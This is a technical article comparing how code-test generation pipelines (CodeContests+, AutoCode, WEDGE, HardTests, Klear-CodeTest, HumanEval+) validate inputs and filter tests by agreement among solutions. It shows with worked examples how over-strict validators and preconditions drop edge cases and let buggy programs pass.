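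The printed prompts contain no validator, but they instruct the model to replace any command whose input makes correct programs fail. This protects against invalid inputs, but it can also discard valid ones. The submission for 392D that passed the official tests would count as correct, so the input that exposed its bug would look like a bad test. The prompts also instruct the model to summarise the constraints at the start, and they include this summary in every later round. If the summary listed 1 as the minimum exponent, the model might avoid zeros even though no program rejects them.

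Cai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The model scored 25.05% on LiveCodeBench before training, 27.10% after training on CodeContests, 29.61% with the largest release of CodeContests+ and 34.57% with CodeContests-O. The last gain is much larger than the 1.5 points in the earlier experiment and came with fewer than half as many tests per task. The generators, commands and checkers also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the absence of a strict validator.

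## AutoCode: choosing a validator with forty labelled inputs

The sample check in CodeContests+ can use only the few valid inputs printed in the task statement. AutoCode, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2025, tests validators on 40 further inputs, most of them illegal.

A language model reads the problem statement and writes 10 valid inputs and 30 "near-valid" ones, which break a rule but would become valid after a small change. The same model then writes three candidate validators. AutoCode runs each candidate on all 40 inputs and keeps the one that classifies the most correctly. Nobody revises the chosen validator, so any remaining faults stay in it.

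The chosen validator filters every input the generators produce. One generation strategy lists all small inputs, another draws large random and extreme ones, and a third builds inputs that make slow programs exceed the time limit. AutoCode then removes duplicates from the accepted inputs, balances the rest by size, structure and difficulty, and samples the final suite. For most tasks about lists, the small inputs should include a list with one element. If the final suite has none, either the validator or the sampling has probably removed it. Unlike CodeContests+, the published AutoCode algorithm does not rewrite a generator after a rejection, so a developer who repaired the validator could recover the lost inputs by running the generators again.

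### A pair of inputs on either side of a limit

Zhou and colleagues illustrate near-valid inputs with a task called "Perpendicular Segments". The input gives the width and height of a rectangle, each at most 1,000, and a length K of at most 1,414. The program must find two perpendicular segments inside the rectangle that are each at least K long and have endpoints with whole-number coordinates. The statement guarantees that an answer exists.

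The input 4 4 5 is valid because the diagonals of a 4-by-4 square are perpendicular and each is √32, or about 5.66, long. The input 4 4 6 is illegal because no segment of length 6 fits in that square. Since K is a whole number, a validator that classifies both inputs correctly must have the correct limit on K for this square. Rejecting 4 4 100 would show only that the limit is below 100. The valid input, 4 4 5, catches validators that are too strict. For example, a validator that considered only horizontal and vertical segments would require K ≤ 4 and reject it.

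But a pair fixes the limit in only one place. For this task, an answer exists exactly when K is at most √2 times the shorter side. (The diagonals of a square with that side reach this length. And of any two perpendicular segments, at least one extends no further along the long side than along the short side, so it cannot be longer than this.)

A candidate validator might use 1.4 in place of √2. It would classify the printed pair correctly, accept the sample input and agree with the exact rule whenever the shorter side is 16 or less. But it would reject 17 17 24, which is valid, because 1.4 × 17 is 23.8 and √2 × 17 is about 24.04. In the largest square, it would reject every K from 1,401 to 1,414. A program with the same mistake might divide K by 1.4, round up and draw the diagonals of a square with that side. Its segments would leave the rectangle on exactly the inputs that the validator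 rejects, so no accepted test would expose the program's mistake. One more valid input, 1000 1000 1414, would have revealed the validator's mistake.

The condition here fits on one line, but a guarantee that an answer exists can be much harder to check. Shi and colleagues give the example of a graph that must contain a path that visits every point exactly once. Human experts wrote or repaired the validator or checker in such cases, which made up less than 5% of the total and were mostly difficult problems.

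### How a count weighs the two errors

AutoCode's count gives all 40 inputs equal weight, and 30 of them are illegal. This can favour the stricter validator, as a constructed example shows for the gap task, where a program prints the largest gap between neighbours in a sorted list.

Validator X requires at least two different values in the list. It rejects all 30 illegal inputs, but it also rejects two of the 10 valid ones: a list with one element and a list of equal numbers. Validator Y accepts all 10 valid inputs, but it does not check the upper limit on the values, so it also accepts three illegal lists that contain 1,000,000,001.

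| Validator | Valid inputs accepted (of 10) | Illegal inputs rejected (of 30) | Correct (of 40) | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 30 | 38 | 0.90 |
| Y | 10 | 27 | 37 | 0.95 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |

AutoCode would keep X. A program that crashes on lists with a single distinct value would then pass every test. Y would do little harm in this case, because 1,000,000,001 still fits into a 32-bit integer and a correct program would print the right gap. If we average each validator's accuracy on valid inputs and its accuracy on illegal inputs, Y scores 0.95 and X scores 0.90.

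If a validator wrongly rejects *a* valid inputs and wrongly accepts *b* illegal ones, the count falls by *a* + *b* and the average falls by *a*/20 + *b*/60. One wrongly rejected input therefore lowers the average as much as three wrongly accepted ones. The count weights both errors equally, so a validator that rejects everything still gets 30 out of 40.

The share of valid inputs is also probably lower in AutoCode's test set than in the inputs a validator will later check. Only a quarter of AutoCode's 40 inputs are valid, whereas in CodeContests the validators written by Wang and colleagues accepted about two thirds of the generated tests. A score of 38 is therefore a poor guide to how often a validator will be right in use.

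Zhou and colleagues do not explain the ratio of 10 to 30, but they say they worry about illegal inputs because these make correct programs fail. The existing datasets they examined fail correct programs more often than they pass incorrect ones. One malformed test can fail every correct program for a task, whereas one missing edge input helps only the programs with that bug. There are also usually more ways to break a statement's rules than limits to reach, so it makes sense to write more illegal inputs than valid ones.

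This is a good reason to have 30 illegal inputs, but not to weight them by their number. The average also uses all 30. Zhou and colleagues also write that they pay particular attention to false positives, which an over-strict validator causes, because they want the suites to serve as a training reward.

AutoCode already uses a rule that would avoid this problem when it chooses an interactor, the program that exchanges messages with a submission in an interactive task. It again has three candidates, and it ranks them first by whether they accept the reference solution, then by how many deliberately damaged copies of that solution they reject. If AutoCode ranked validators in the same order, by valid inputs accepted and then by illegal inputs rejected, it would pick Y. On its own, this rule would be too lenient, because a validator that accepted everything would beat one that wrongly rejected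 a single valid input.

Another option is to keep the two errors separate. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how well models write preconditions and postconditions (conditions on a function's results). It uses 50 valid and 50 invalid inputs for most of its 2,494 short programming problems. A precondition fails on "correctness" if it rejects any valid input and on "completeness" if it accepts any invalid input. X and Y would both fail, each for a recorded reason. A pipeline must eventually choose a validator, but it could use the two scores to decide when to ask the model for new candidates.

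### Labels from the same model

In AutoCode, the model that writes the 40 inputs also labels each one valid or invalid. Zhou and colleagues describe the inputs as validated, but their algorithm has no step that checks the labels.

A wrong label is especially harmful on a near-valid input, because the model writes these inputs to fall just outside the limit and may have the limit wrong. In task 309C, the exponents start at 0. A model that misread the minimum as 1 could easily write an input with exponent 0 and label it illegal. If the other 39 labels were right, a correct validator would accept this input and score 39. If none of the 10 valid inputs contained a zero, a validator that rejected zero but was otherwise correct would score 40, and AutoCode would choose it over the correct one.

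Three candidates offer little protection if they share a misreading. They all come from one model reading one statement, so a confusing phrase such as 1 ≤ 2^(b_j) is likely to mislead them together. If each candidate had a 20% chance of misreading a limit, all three would misread it only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but shared errors move that figure towards 20%. When all three make the same mistake, even a correctly labelled zero would lower every score by one and leave the choice unchanged. AutoCode keeps the best of the three however low its score is, so it doesn't flag valid inputs that every candidate rejects. A developer could log these cases and compare the inputs with the statement by hand.

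Chen and colleagues took their labels from each problem's official online judge instead of from the models. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max write inputs, submitted each one to the judge, and labelled it valid if the judge accepted it and invalid if the judge rejected it. They repeated this until they had 50 of each, although some problems permit fewer than 50 valid inputs. A model's misunderstanding can still affect which inputs it writes, but it no longer causes valid inputs to be labelled invalid. The method needs a judge that will run inputs supplied by outsiders.

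### Five suites on the same human programs

To compare finished suites, Zhou and colleagues took the 7,538 problems common to four earlier datasets: CodeContests, CodeContests+, HardTests and TACO. For TACO, an older dataset, a language model wrote the test inputs directly. For each problem, they drew 13 correct and 13 incorrect human submissions from CodeContests, 195,988 in total. They built AutoCode's suites with OpenAI's o3 model.

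In the table, consistency is the share of submissions on which a suite agrees with the official verdict. The last column follows from the two error rates because there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect submissions.

| Suite | Consistency | Incorrect programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Share of passing programs that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% | 12.5% |
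| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 11.2% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% | 13.6% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% | 14.0% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% | 4.1% |

AutoCode's two error rates are each about half of the best earlier figure, although it still fails one correct program in seven. The comparison is between whole pipelines that also use different models, so it does not show how much the choice of validator contributed.

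CodeContests+ fails far fewer correct programs than CodeContests but passes slightly more incorrect ones, 8.6% against 7.7%. This increase cannot be attributed to the validators, because Wang and colleagues also replaced the generators, added checkers, and changed the number of tests from an average of 101 per task to between 25 and 98, depending on the release. Over-strict validators could produce this pattern by removing edge inputs, but a generator that never produces a one-element list has the same effect as a validator that rejects it.

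The false positive rate could have risen even if every new validator were perfect, because CodeContests gets some of its low rate from invalid tests that nearly every program fails, including incorrect ones. Among the four older suites, those that fail fewer correct programs always pass more incorrect ones. The last column accounts for this, and it shows that a program that passes CodeContests+ is slightly less likely to be wrong than one that passes CodeContests.

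Zhou and colleagues report that CodeContests fails 46.3% of correct programs. That is closer to the high rate implied by Wang and colleagues than to the 15% from Cai and colleagues, although all three studies selected their programs differently.

### What the ablations measured

For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues used 720 recent, unfiltered Codeforces problems, including interactive ones. Each problem has 33 programs written by various language models, and the official judge accepted a quarter of them. This setup is closer to how a suite would be used in training. GPT-5-High built the suites, which matched 98.7% of the official verdicts overall and all 33 verdicts on 85.6% of the problems.

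The paper's abstract compares AutoCode's consistency of nearly 99% with less than 81% for HardTests. Zhou and colleagues kept this abstract in the version published at ICLR 2026, but the two figures come from different benchmarks. On the same problems, AutoCode reaches 91.1% and HardTests 81.0%. Zhou and colleagues could not run the older pipelines on the 720 problems because those pipelines' test-generation code is not public.

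They did use the 720 problems for ablations, in which they removed one component at a time and measured the error rates again.

| Component removed | Consistency | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Exhaustive small inputs | 98.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Random and extreme inputs | 98.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Inputs that expose slow programs | 98.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
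| Prompt optimisation | 98.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Selection tests for validators and for checkers | not given | not given | 1.3% and 1.4% |

Removing the exhaustive inputs raised the false positive rate by 0.4 points, or about 70 of the roughly 17,800 incorrect programs. This is the experiment's closest test of what happens when small edge inputs disappear, but it is only a rough guide. An over-strict validator could have a larger effect, because it would also discard the small inputs that the other generators still supplied. The effect could also be smaller, because a real validator would reject only particular kinds of input on particular problems.

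The selection tests had a much smaller measured effect. The false negative rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3% without one set and to 1.4% without the other, presumably the validator's and the checker's in that order. About 5,900 of the programs were correct, so a rise of 0.1 points means that about six more of them failed. An average problem has about eight correct programs, so a single invalid test on one problem could account for that rise. Both rises are also within the 0.3-point margin of error on the 1.2%. Zhou and colleagues write that selection mainly helps weaker models avoid logical errors, so the benefit might be larger with a model less capable than GPT-5-High.

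Zhou and colleagues give no false positive rate for this ablation, so it cannot show whether choosing validators by count lets more buggy programs pass. They also do not report how many valid inputs the chosen validators reject.

About 230 incorrect programs passed the full system's test suites, so over-strict validators can account for at most about 230 false positives in this experiment. These programs make up nearly 4% of those that passed, all of which a training run would reward. To find out how many passed because of an over-strict validator, a researcher could collect the inputs that the validators rejected, pick out the valid ones by hand and run the 230 programs on them.

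## WEDGE and HardTests: existing tests and agreement among solutions

In AutoCode, the model that writes a validator also writes and labels the inputs that test it, so one misreading of the problem statement can affect both the validator and its tests. WEDGE and HardTests use evidence from outside the model. WEDGE, the system in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, runs its validators on tests that contest platforms have used. Both systems also run human solutions on the new inputs and compare the solutions' outputs.

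### Validators that must accept the official tests

WEDGE searches for inputs that make programs run slowly. Its fuzzer repeatedly alters existing inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of a program, but many of the altered inputs break the task's rules. GPT-4o therefore writes a validator for each problem as a Python script. WEDGE runs the script on the problem's public tests (the samples in the statement) and private tests (those the platform used for judging), all of which should be valid. If the script rejects a test, WEDGE returns the error message to GPT-4o, which revises the script. This repeats until the script accepts every test. If the attempts run out first, WEDGE drops the problem.

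The loop produced 289 validators within five rounds, 280 of them in the first. If it ran on all 300 problems the experiment started from, 20 first drafts, or one in 15, failed on an input known to be valid, and revision repaired only nine. This is only a rough estimate of how often a model's first validator is too strict, because some drafts may have crashed instead of rejecting the input, and the loop would have missed any that were too strict only on other inputs.

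A validator that leaves the loop has not wrongly rejected any official test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests there are and what they contain. Training problems in CodeContests have on average 2.0 samples and 14.8 private tests, or about 17 in total. If these were random valid inputs, 17 tests would expose a fault that affects one valid input in 10 with probability 83%, compared with 19% for the two samples alone. For a fault that affects one in 100, the probabilities would be 16% with 17 tests and 2% with two. Private tests probably expose faults more often than random inputs would, because contest setters choose them to catch mistakes.

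Like the sample check in CodeContests+, the loop cannot detect a validator that is too lenient. Every correction also pushes the script towards accepting more inputs. This helps with over-strictness, but WEDGE then needs another filter for invalid inputs.

### Why the official tests are short

To assemble CodeContests, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*) took the sample tests from the problem statements and the hidden tests from the result pages that Codeforces opens after a contest. But those pages truncate tests longer than about 400 characters.

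In the gap task, a program finds the largest gap in a sorted list, which the problem statement allows to have up to 200,000 numbers. 400 characters hold about 200 one-digit numbers or 40 nine-digit ones, so a validator with a limit of 1,000 numbers would accept every official test that fits on the page. So would a validator that compares all pairs of numbers and times out on a full-size list. Both would pass the loop and then reject the largest inputs.

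The gap affects long inputs more than inputs with large values. In Codeforces 633A, an example from the WEDGE paper, the input is three whole numbers, at most 100, 100 and 10,000. The largest input has only 13 characters, so the official tests can include it and show whether a validator has the upper limits right.

Missing long tests matter for WEDGE because large inputs often make programs run slowly. They also matter for rewards. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that 30.0% of incorrect programs written by three language models exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of incorrect human programs.

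Li and colleagues also added mutated tests, but none of the mutations they describe makes a list longer, so mutating a short test doesn't produce a long one. They then examined one passing program for each of 50 problems that their model had solved according to the new tests. Only 4% were wrong, but 46% were either wrong or too slow.

(If cut-off tests had stayed in the dataset, a correct validator would reject them because the list would have fewer numbers than its first line promises. The 280 successes in the first round suggest that such damage is rare.)

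Running the CodeContests+ validators on the official tests could also show how strict the validators are. Wang and colleagues report a 67.1% pass rate for the old tests, but that figure combines official and mutated tests. If a validator rejected an undamaged official test, that would be a proven wrongful rejection, and finding it would take no human judgement. Like WEDGE's loop, this check would miss faults at maximal sizes.

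### Agreement as a validator

An agreement filter runs an input through several programs believed to be correct and keeps the input only if their outputs match. It is in effect a validator because it decides which inputs enter the test suite, although it never checks them against the task's constraints. Li and colleagues used one for their mutated tests, requiring 30 correct solutions to produce the same output on each input.

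WEDGE applies its agreement filter after the model-written validator. It runs all the solutions labelled correct on each input and discards the input if more than 5% of their results are inconsistent. The experiment includes only problems with at least 10 correct solutions and a single right output for each input, so differences in output cannot come from multiple valid answers.

HardTests has a looser rule. Its pipeline collects up to eight human solutions per problem, giving priority to those from more reliable sources, and runs them on all the inputs the validator accepted. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline uses the inputs on which they agree, with their shared outputs, as the test suite.

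In the paper's rule, 90% is the share of inputs on which solutions must agree, and two solutions are enough. The ICLR 2026 slides for *HARDTESTGEN* describe this as running all the solutions and keeping outputs with at least 90% consensus, which could be read as requiring 90% of the solutions to agree on each input. With eight solutions, that would require all eight to agree, since seven are only 87.5%.

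The paper's rule can still remove a whole class of edge inputs, especially when those inputs are rare in the suite. Suppose a suite has 100 ordinary inputs and 10 lists with n = 1, and one solution in a pair crashes on those lists. The two solutions agree on 100 of 110 inputs, or 90.9%, so the pipeline accepts the pair and drops all 10 lists. With 20 such lists, agreement falls to 83% and the pipeline has to find another pair.

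### What HardTests asks of its validators

The HardTests prompt for writing validators lets the model skip a check that would take too long or make the code too complex. It gives rough limits, such as linear time for lists of up to a million elements. The validator must still check everything the problem statement guarantees when that is practical.

The prompt gives two examples. In the first, the statement guarantees that some sticks cannot form a polygon, and the validator should check this because it only has to compare the longest stick with the sum of the others. In the second, the input is a list of sums calculated from a hidden ordering of the numbers 1 to n. Checking that such an ordering exists would require solving the task, so the validator should check only n and the length of the list.

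Letting the model leave out a check makes the validator less likely to reject a valid input or time out on a long one. Some invalid inputs then get through, but the agreement filter may catch them later. For example, if no ordering matches the sums, two correct solutions may well crash or print different results.

The pipeline also increases the risk by including the finished validator in the prompt when the model writes the input generators. If the validator wrongly requires n ≥ 2, the model may copy that limit into its generators, in which case no input with n = 1 reaches the filter. As in CodeContests+, repairing the validator would then not restore the missing inputs, but here they can be lost before the validator has rejected anything.

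The paper comes close to such a mistake with the validator it prints for Codeforces 1096A. Each line of the input gives a range from l to r, and the program must find two different numbers in the range, one divisible by the other. The problem statement guarantees that such a pair exists, which is true exactly when 2l ≤ r. The validator checks this condition correctly, but the paper's note beside the problem gives it as 2l < r. A validator based on the note would reject the range from 1 to 2, whose solution is 1 and 2. A program with the same mistake might print −1 for that range and would pass every remaining test.

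Even with the correct validator, the suite for 1096A probably lacks this case, because the generator is very unlikely to produce it. The printed generator picks l at random and then r at random from 2l upwards. Over 20 runs with about 500 ranges each, the chance that at least one range has r = 2l is about 1 in 5,000. The inputs that the model wrote directly also lack the case, and the model classified this problem as needing no special edge cases. For another problem, 1141A, which asks whether one number can be turned into another, the model did write a generator for the case in which the two are equal.

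### The problems that HardTests lost

Of the 47,100 collected problems, about 32,500 had a human solution and used standard input and output. The pipeline produced tests for 26,600 of these, or 81.9%.

| Main reason for failure | Share of the 32,500 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All the supposedly correct solutions were wrong | 6.62% | 2,150 |
| The agreement filter removed every output | 5.85% | 1,900 |
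| No valid inputs | 3.72% | 1,200 |

The last row may include some very strict validators, because a validator that rejects everything leaves no valid inputs. Such validators don't directly harm the reward, since their problems never enter the dataset. But a validator that rejects only one kind of edge input still accepts plenty of others, so its problem counts as a success. The yield is therefore a poor measure of the faults that matter most for training.

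The second row is also ambiguous, because the solutions may have disagreed for any of three reasons, each needing a different fix. The inputs may have been malformed, some solutions may have been wrong, or the program that compares outputs may have treated equally good answers as different.

*HARDTESTGEN* used GRPO to train the open-weight model Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that HardTests shares with TACO, once with each dataset's tests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 38.5% at the first attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with HardTests' tests. The trained models differ by about two or three problems. With 10 attempts per problem, the scores were 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with HardTests' tests, a gap of eight problems. The comparison covers whole test suites, so it does not show how much the validators or the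 agreement filter contributed.

### Klear-CodeTest: two solutions and no validator

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses no validator. A language model writes one generator for 80 regular inputs and another for 20 corner cases. Two reference solutions run on each input within the problem's time and memory limits, and the input enters the suite if their outputs match. The method produced suites for 27,965 of 28,315 problems, with an average of 86 tests each. This yield is higher than HardTests', but Fu and colleagues had already checked the reference solutions against existing tests and kept only problems with at least two.

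Without a validator, a misread constraint cannot cause a rejection at this stage. If the generator for 309C produces exponents of zero and both reference solutions handle them, the suite will include them.

Relying on agreement among solutions can let invalid inputs become tests. Fu and colleagues' description of corner cases includes empty and even invalid inputs. In the gap task, where n is at least 1, a generator might produce an empty list. If two reference solutions both printed 0 for it, the empty list would become a test. A correct program that reads the first element without checking for an empty list would then crash and lose its reward, although the problem doesn't require it to handle that input.

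The method can also lose the largest valid inputs. When a reference solution exceeds the time limit, the model receives the error and revises the generator, for up to three rounds. If the solution is correct but a little too slow in this environment, the easiest revision is to generate smaller inputs. The reference solution then acts as a validator with a lower size limit than the problem statement sets.

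Fu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8% for their tests, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the generated tests in CodeContests. These figures are hard to interpret because they labelled a program correct only if it passed a combined set of tests that included their own. By that definition, no correct program could fail their tests, so their true positive rate should be 100%.

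### Valid inputs that split correct programs

Agreement filters can discard valid edge inputs, because a solution that passed all the official tests can still have a bug. If it mishandles a valid input that the other solutions handle correctly, the outputs differ and the filter discards the input. That input may be one of the most useful tests in the pool, since it would have caught a bug that the official judge missed.

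If each of eight solutions independently mishandles a valid input with probability 5%, all eight print the right output with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%. A filter that requires all eight to agree would lose such an input about a third of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the actual agreement rules, and for inputs that each solution mishandles with probability 10%. The calculation ignores the small chance that solutions agree on a wrong output. The table also includes *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), which trains a model to write tests and accepts an expected output only if at least five reference programs support it and none disagrees or times out.

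| Filter | Solutions that must agree | Kept if each errs with probability 5% | Kept if each errs with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, mutated tests | all 30 | 21% | 4% |
| WEDGE with 10 solutions | all 10 | 60% | 35% |
| WEDGE with 100 solutions | at least 95 | 62% | 6% |
| *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* with five programs | all 5 | 77% | 59% |
| HardTests, after choosing a pair | both | 90% | 81% |
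| Klear-CodeTest | both | 90% | 81% |

When there are many solutions, WEDGE's rule keeps nearly every input that only 1% of them mishandle and discards nearly every input that 10% mishandle. It will therefore almost certainly discard an edge case that many experienced contestants got wrong.

Errors in real solutions are seldom independent. If all the solutions make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong output, which stays in the suite as the expected answer and causes a correct program to fail. HardTests is especially vulnerable because it needs only two solutions, and two near-copies of one program will easily agree on 90% of inputs.

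The agreement filter is most likely to discard valid edge inputs that the official tests lack, such as the one CodeContests+ produced for Codeforces 392D. Accepted solutions should agree on edge inputs that the official tests include. For example, if the judge had tested n = 1, it would not have accepted a program that crashed on that input.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems in CodeContests. Additional random tests exposed wrong solutions for 43.1% of the problems. But each problem had about 577 solutions on average, and it counted if even one was wrong. If exactly one of 577 is wrong, a random choice of eight includes it only 1.4% of the time. The experiment therefore confirms that some accepted solutions contain hidden bugs, but it doesn't show that a small panel often includes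 one of them.

### Most disputed inputs are malformed

Malformed inputs also cause disagreement, and they are much more common. When a problem statement guarantees that a number is positive, one correct program may divide by it and another may use it as a loop limit. If the number is zero, the first crashes and the second prints something.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found inputs of this kind among the mutated tests in CodeContests. Of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had solutions that were labelled correct but failed the tests. Some failures came from malformed inputs and others from problems that allow several right answers. These mutated tests had passed the 30-solution filter, so agreement among 30 programs does not guarantee that an input is valid.

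Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured how often disputed inputs are valid in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They used one accepted program to produce the expected outputs and selected inputs that appeared to expose buggy submissions. When they ran the other accepted programs on the selected inputs, at least one program failed or disagreed on 1,110 different inputs. Two doctoral students in software engineering separately judged whether 300 of these disputed inputs were valid, seeing only the problem statement, the public examples and the input. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the researchers estimated that both students would judge 94.41% of the disputed inputs invalid and 3.60% valid.

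On these figures, discarding a disputed input is right about 26 times for every time it is wrong. Keeping every disputed input would be a mistake, because an input that seems to expose many buggy programs may be malformed.

The share of disputed inputs that are valid would have been higher than 3.60% if Liang and colleagues had first filtered the inputs with a good validator. If a validator removed nine tenths of the invalid inputs and kept all the valid ones, about 28% of the remaining disputed inputs would be valid. WEDGE and HardTests both run a validator first, so the inputs they discard for disagreement may deserve more attention than the 3.60% suggests.

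### How to triage disputed inputs

A developer can use the validator and the solutions to check each other. This requires running the solutions on at least a sample of the rejected inputs too.

| Validator | Solutions | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | agree | valid input | keep it |
| accepts | disagree | missed constraint, several right answers, or a bug in an accepted solution | review it |
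| rejects | agree | over-strict validator or a harmless invalid input | compare the violated constraint with the statement |
| rejects | disagree | usually an invalid input | discard most, but review a sample |

The third row is the most useful for finding over-strict validators. For 309C, the validator rejected every input with zero exponents, though correct solutions would agree on them. But agreement alone does not prove that the validator is wrong. In the gap task, correct programs would also agree on a list containing 1,000,000,001, which is just above the limit. The developer has to check whether the violated constraint is in the statement.

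In the second row, the developer should separate timeouts from differing outputs. A solution that times out on a maximal input has not given a wrong answer, and the developer can rerun it with a longer limit. If the remaining outputs differ, a checker can show whether more than one is correct.

For small inputs, a brute-force program can often determine the expected output. In 309C, it could try every way of placing three one-cell arrays in a cluster of three cells. The developer still has to check the input against the problem statement, because a brute-force program may also run without error on invalid data. A majority vote among the solutions is less reliable, since most of them may have the same bug.

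If the original judge accepts inputs from outsiders, the developer can use it to check whether a disputed input is valid, as Chen and colleagues did. If the input is valid, the developer should return it to the suite with its confirmed output and remove the "correct" label from the solutions that failed on it. If they keep the label, those solutions will cause the same dispute again when the developer generates new tests.

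## HumanEval+: hand-written preconditions for short functions

Contest statements set explicit input limits, so a developer can check a validator against them. Many other coding tasks ask for one short Python function and describe it in a docstring, a few lines of text at the top of the function. The docstring may not specify whether the argument can be an empty list or zero, so someone has to decide which inputs are valid.

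HumanEval is a set of 164 short-function tasks, each with a docstring, a reference solution and on average fewer than 10 tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used a system called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764 tests and named the result HumanEval+. GPT-4 passed the original tests on 88.4% of the tasks and the extended tests on 76.2%. HumanEval+ is a benchmark for finished models, but a developer can use the same method to build reward tests for short functions, and any weakness in the method would then affect training.

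### Mutating inputs by type

For each task, EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some of the existing test inputs to generate a starting pool of about 30 inputs. It then repeatedly picks an input from the pool and changes it slightly, according to its type. A whole number goes up or down by 1, a list may lose or repeat one item, and a string may lose or repeat a part. If the new input meets the task's precondition, it joins the pool and can be changed again. EvalPlus produces about 1,000 more inputs per task this way within an hour.

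Liu and colleagues wrote the preconditions by hand, as assertions, for 83 of the 164 tasks. (They call them contracts.)

Because only accepted inputs join the pool, an over-strict precondition can cost more than the inputs it rejects. Suppose a function must handle every whole number, but its precondition excludes 0. Steps of 1 can't lead from 1 to −1 without passing through 0, so if ChatGPT supplied only positive numbers, the suite may contain no negative ones. Lists also shrink by one item at a time, so a precondition that wrongly rejects one-element lists blocks the path to the empty list. (EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs, which sometimes provides another route.)

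### One precondition, line by line

In HumanEval task 113, the function takes a list of digit-only strings and must report how many odd digits each string contains. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) prints the task's precondition, which has three assertions.

| Assertion | What it requires | Effect on edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| `type(lst) == list` | the argument is a list | accepts the empty list |
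| `all(isinstance(s, str) for s in lst)` | every item is a string | accepts the empty list, which has no item to fail the test |
| `all(s.isdigit() for s in lst)` | every string consists of digits | rejects any list that contains an empty string |

The precondition in the last row rejects `[""]` because Python's `isdigit` returns False for an empty string. Whether an empty string "consists only of digits" is debatable, and the docstring doesn't specify. Without the assertions, the reference solution accepts the empty string and counts zero odd digits.

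A program might convert each string to a number before counting:

```
sum(int(d) % 2 for d in str(int(s)))
```

This gives the right count for every non-empty string of ordinary length. The conversion drops leading zeros, which doesn't affect the result because zeros are even. On an empty string, `int(s)` raises an error that crashes the program. The precondition rejects every input that would reveal this crash.

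Task 11's precondition, by contrast, accepts empty strings. The task takes two strings of 0s and 1s, and the precondition checks their characters with `set(a).issubset({"0", "1"})`, which is true for an empty string. The two docstrings use almost the same wording, so the difference probably comes from how the two Python functions behave rather than from a decision about empty strings.

The `isdigit` line is too strict if empty strings are permitted, but it is also too lenient. It accepts the superscript "²", which Python counts as a digit, but `int("²")` raises an error, so the reference solution crashes on an input that its precondition allows.

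### Preconditions fitted to the reference

In one passage, Liu and colleagues say the preconditions make the user's intent explicit where the docstring is vague. In another, they say the preconditions are used to filter out inputs that violate the reference solution's requirements. These purposes are equivalent only if the reference solution handles every input the task permits.

A constructed example shows what happens when it doesn't:

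```
def average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of the numbers, or 0 for an empty list."""
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This reference divides by zero on an empty list, although the docstring permits one and gives the answer. An annotator who sees the crash may conclude that empty lists are invalid and add `assert len(numbers) > 0`. EvalPlus would then discard the only input that exposes the bug, and every program with the same bug would pass. ChatGPT could also help hide the bug, since it reads the reference before writing the first inputs and may avoid those that crash it.

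Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. Five mishandled edge cases such as empty lists or strings, ten had faulty logic, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. A precondition fitted to one of the slow references would impose a size limit that the task doesn't have.

Unlike a crash, a wrong answer from the reference doesn't prompt an annotator to exclude the input. Task 124 asks whether a date is valid, and its original reference combined `and` and `or` without brackets, so it applied the rule for 30-day months to every month and classified 31 December 1999 as invalid. None of the original tests exposed this. If the defect had remained, the date would have entered the suite with the wrong expected answer, and correct programs would have failed.

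Liu and colleagues found the 18 defects by writing new references for all the tasks and comparing their outputs with those of the old ones. WEDGE and HardTests compare several human solutions for a similar reason, but HumanEval supplies only one reference per task. Eighteen is a minimum, because the comparison can detect a defect only on inputs that pass the preconditions. If an assertion based on the old `average` had filtered the inputs first, the old and new versions would have agreed on all the remaining inputs.

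Replacing the reference does not remove the old assertion, so a developer who repairs `average` must also delete `assert len(numbers) > 0`. It is safer to write the precondition from the docstring before reading the reference, and to compare the references before filtering anything.

### Seventeen corrected preconditions

The preconditions themselves needed repairs after publication. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus* reproduces the release notes, which list the corrections by task number.

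| Release | Preconditions corrected | Other corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.6 | 0, 3, 9, 53, 75, 129, 148 | reference solution of 140 |
| 0.1.7 | 6, 116, 126 | "extreme inputs" removed from 32 |
| 0.2.0 | 1, 2, 28, 32, 35, 99, 160 | test cases of 0, 3, 9 and 148; prompt of 114 |

(For release 0.1.7, the change list that EvalPlus publishes with the package has 166 instead of 116, but HumanEval's task numbers end at 163.)

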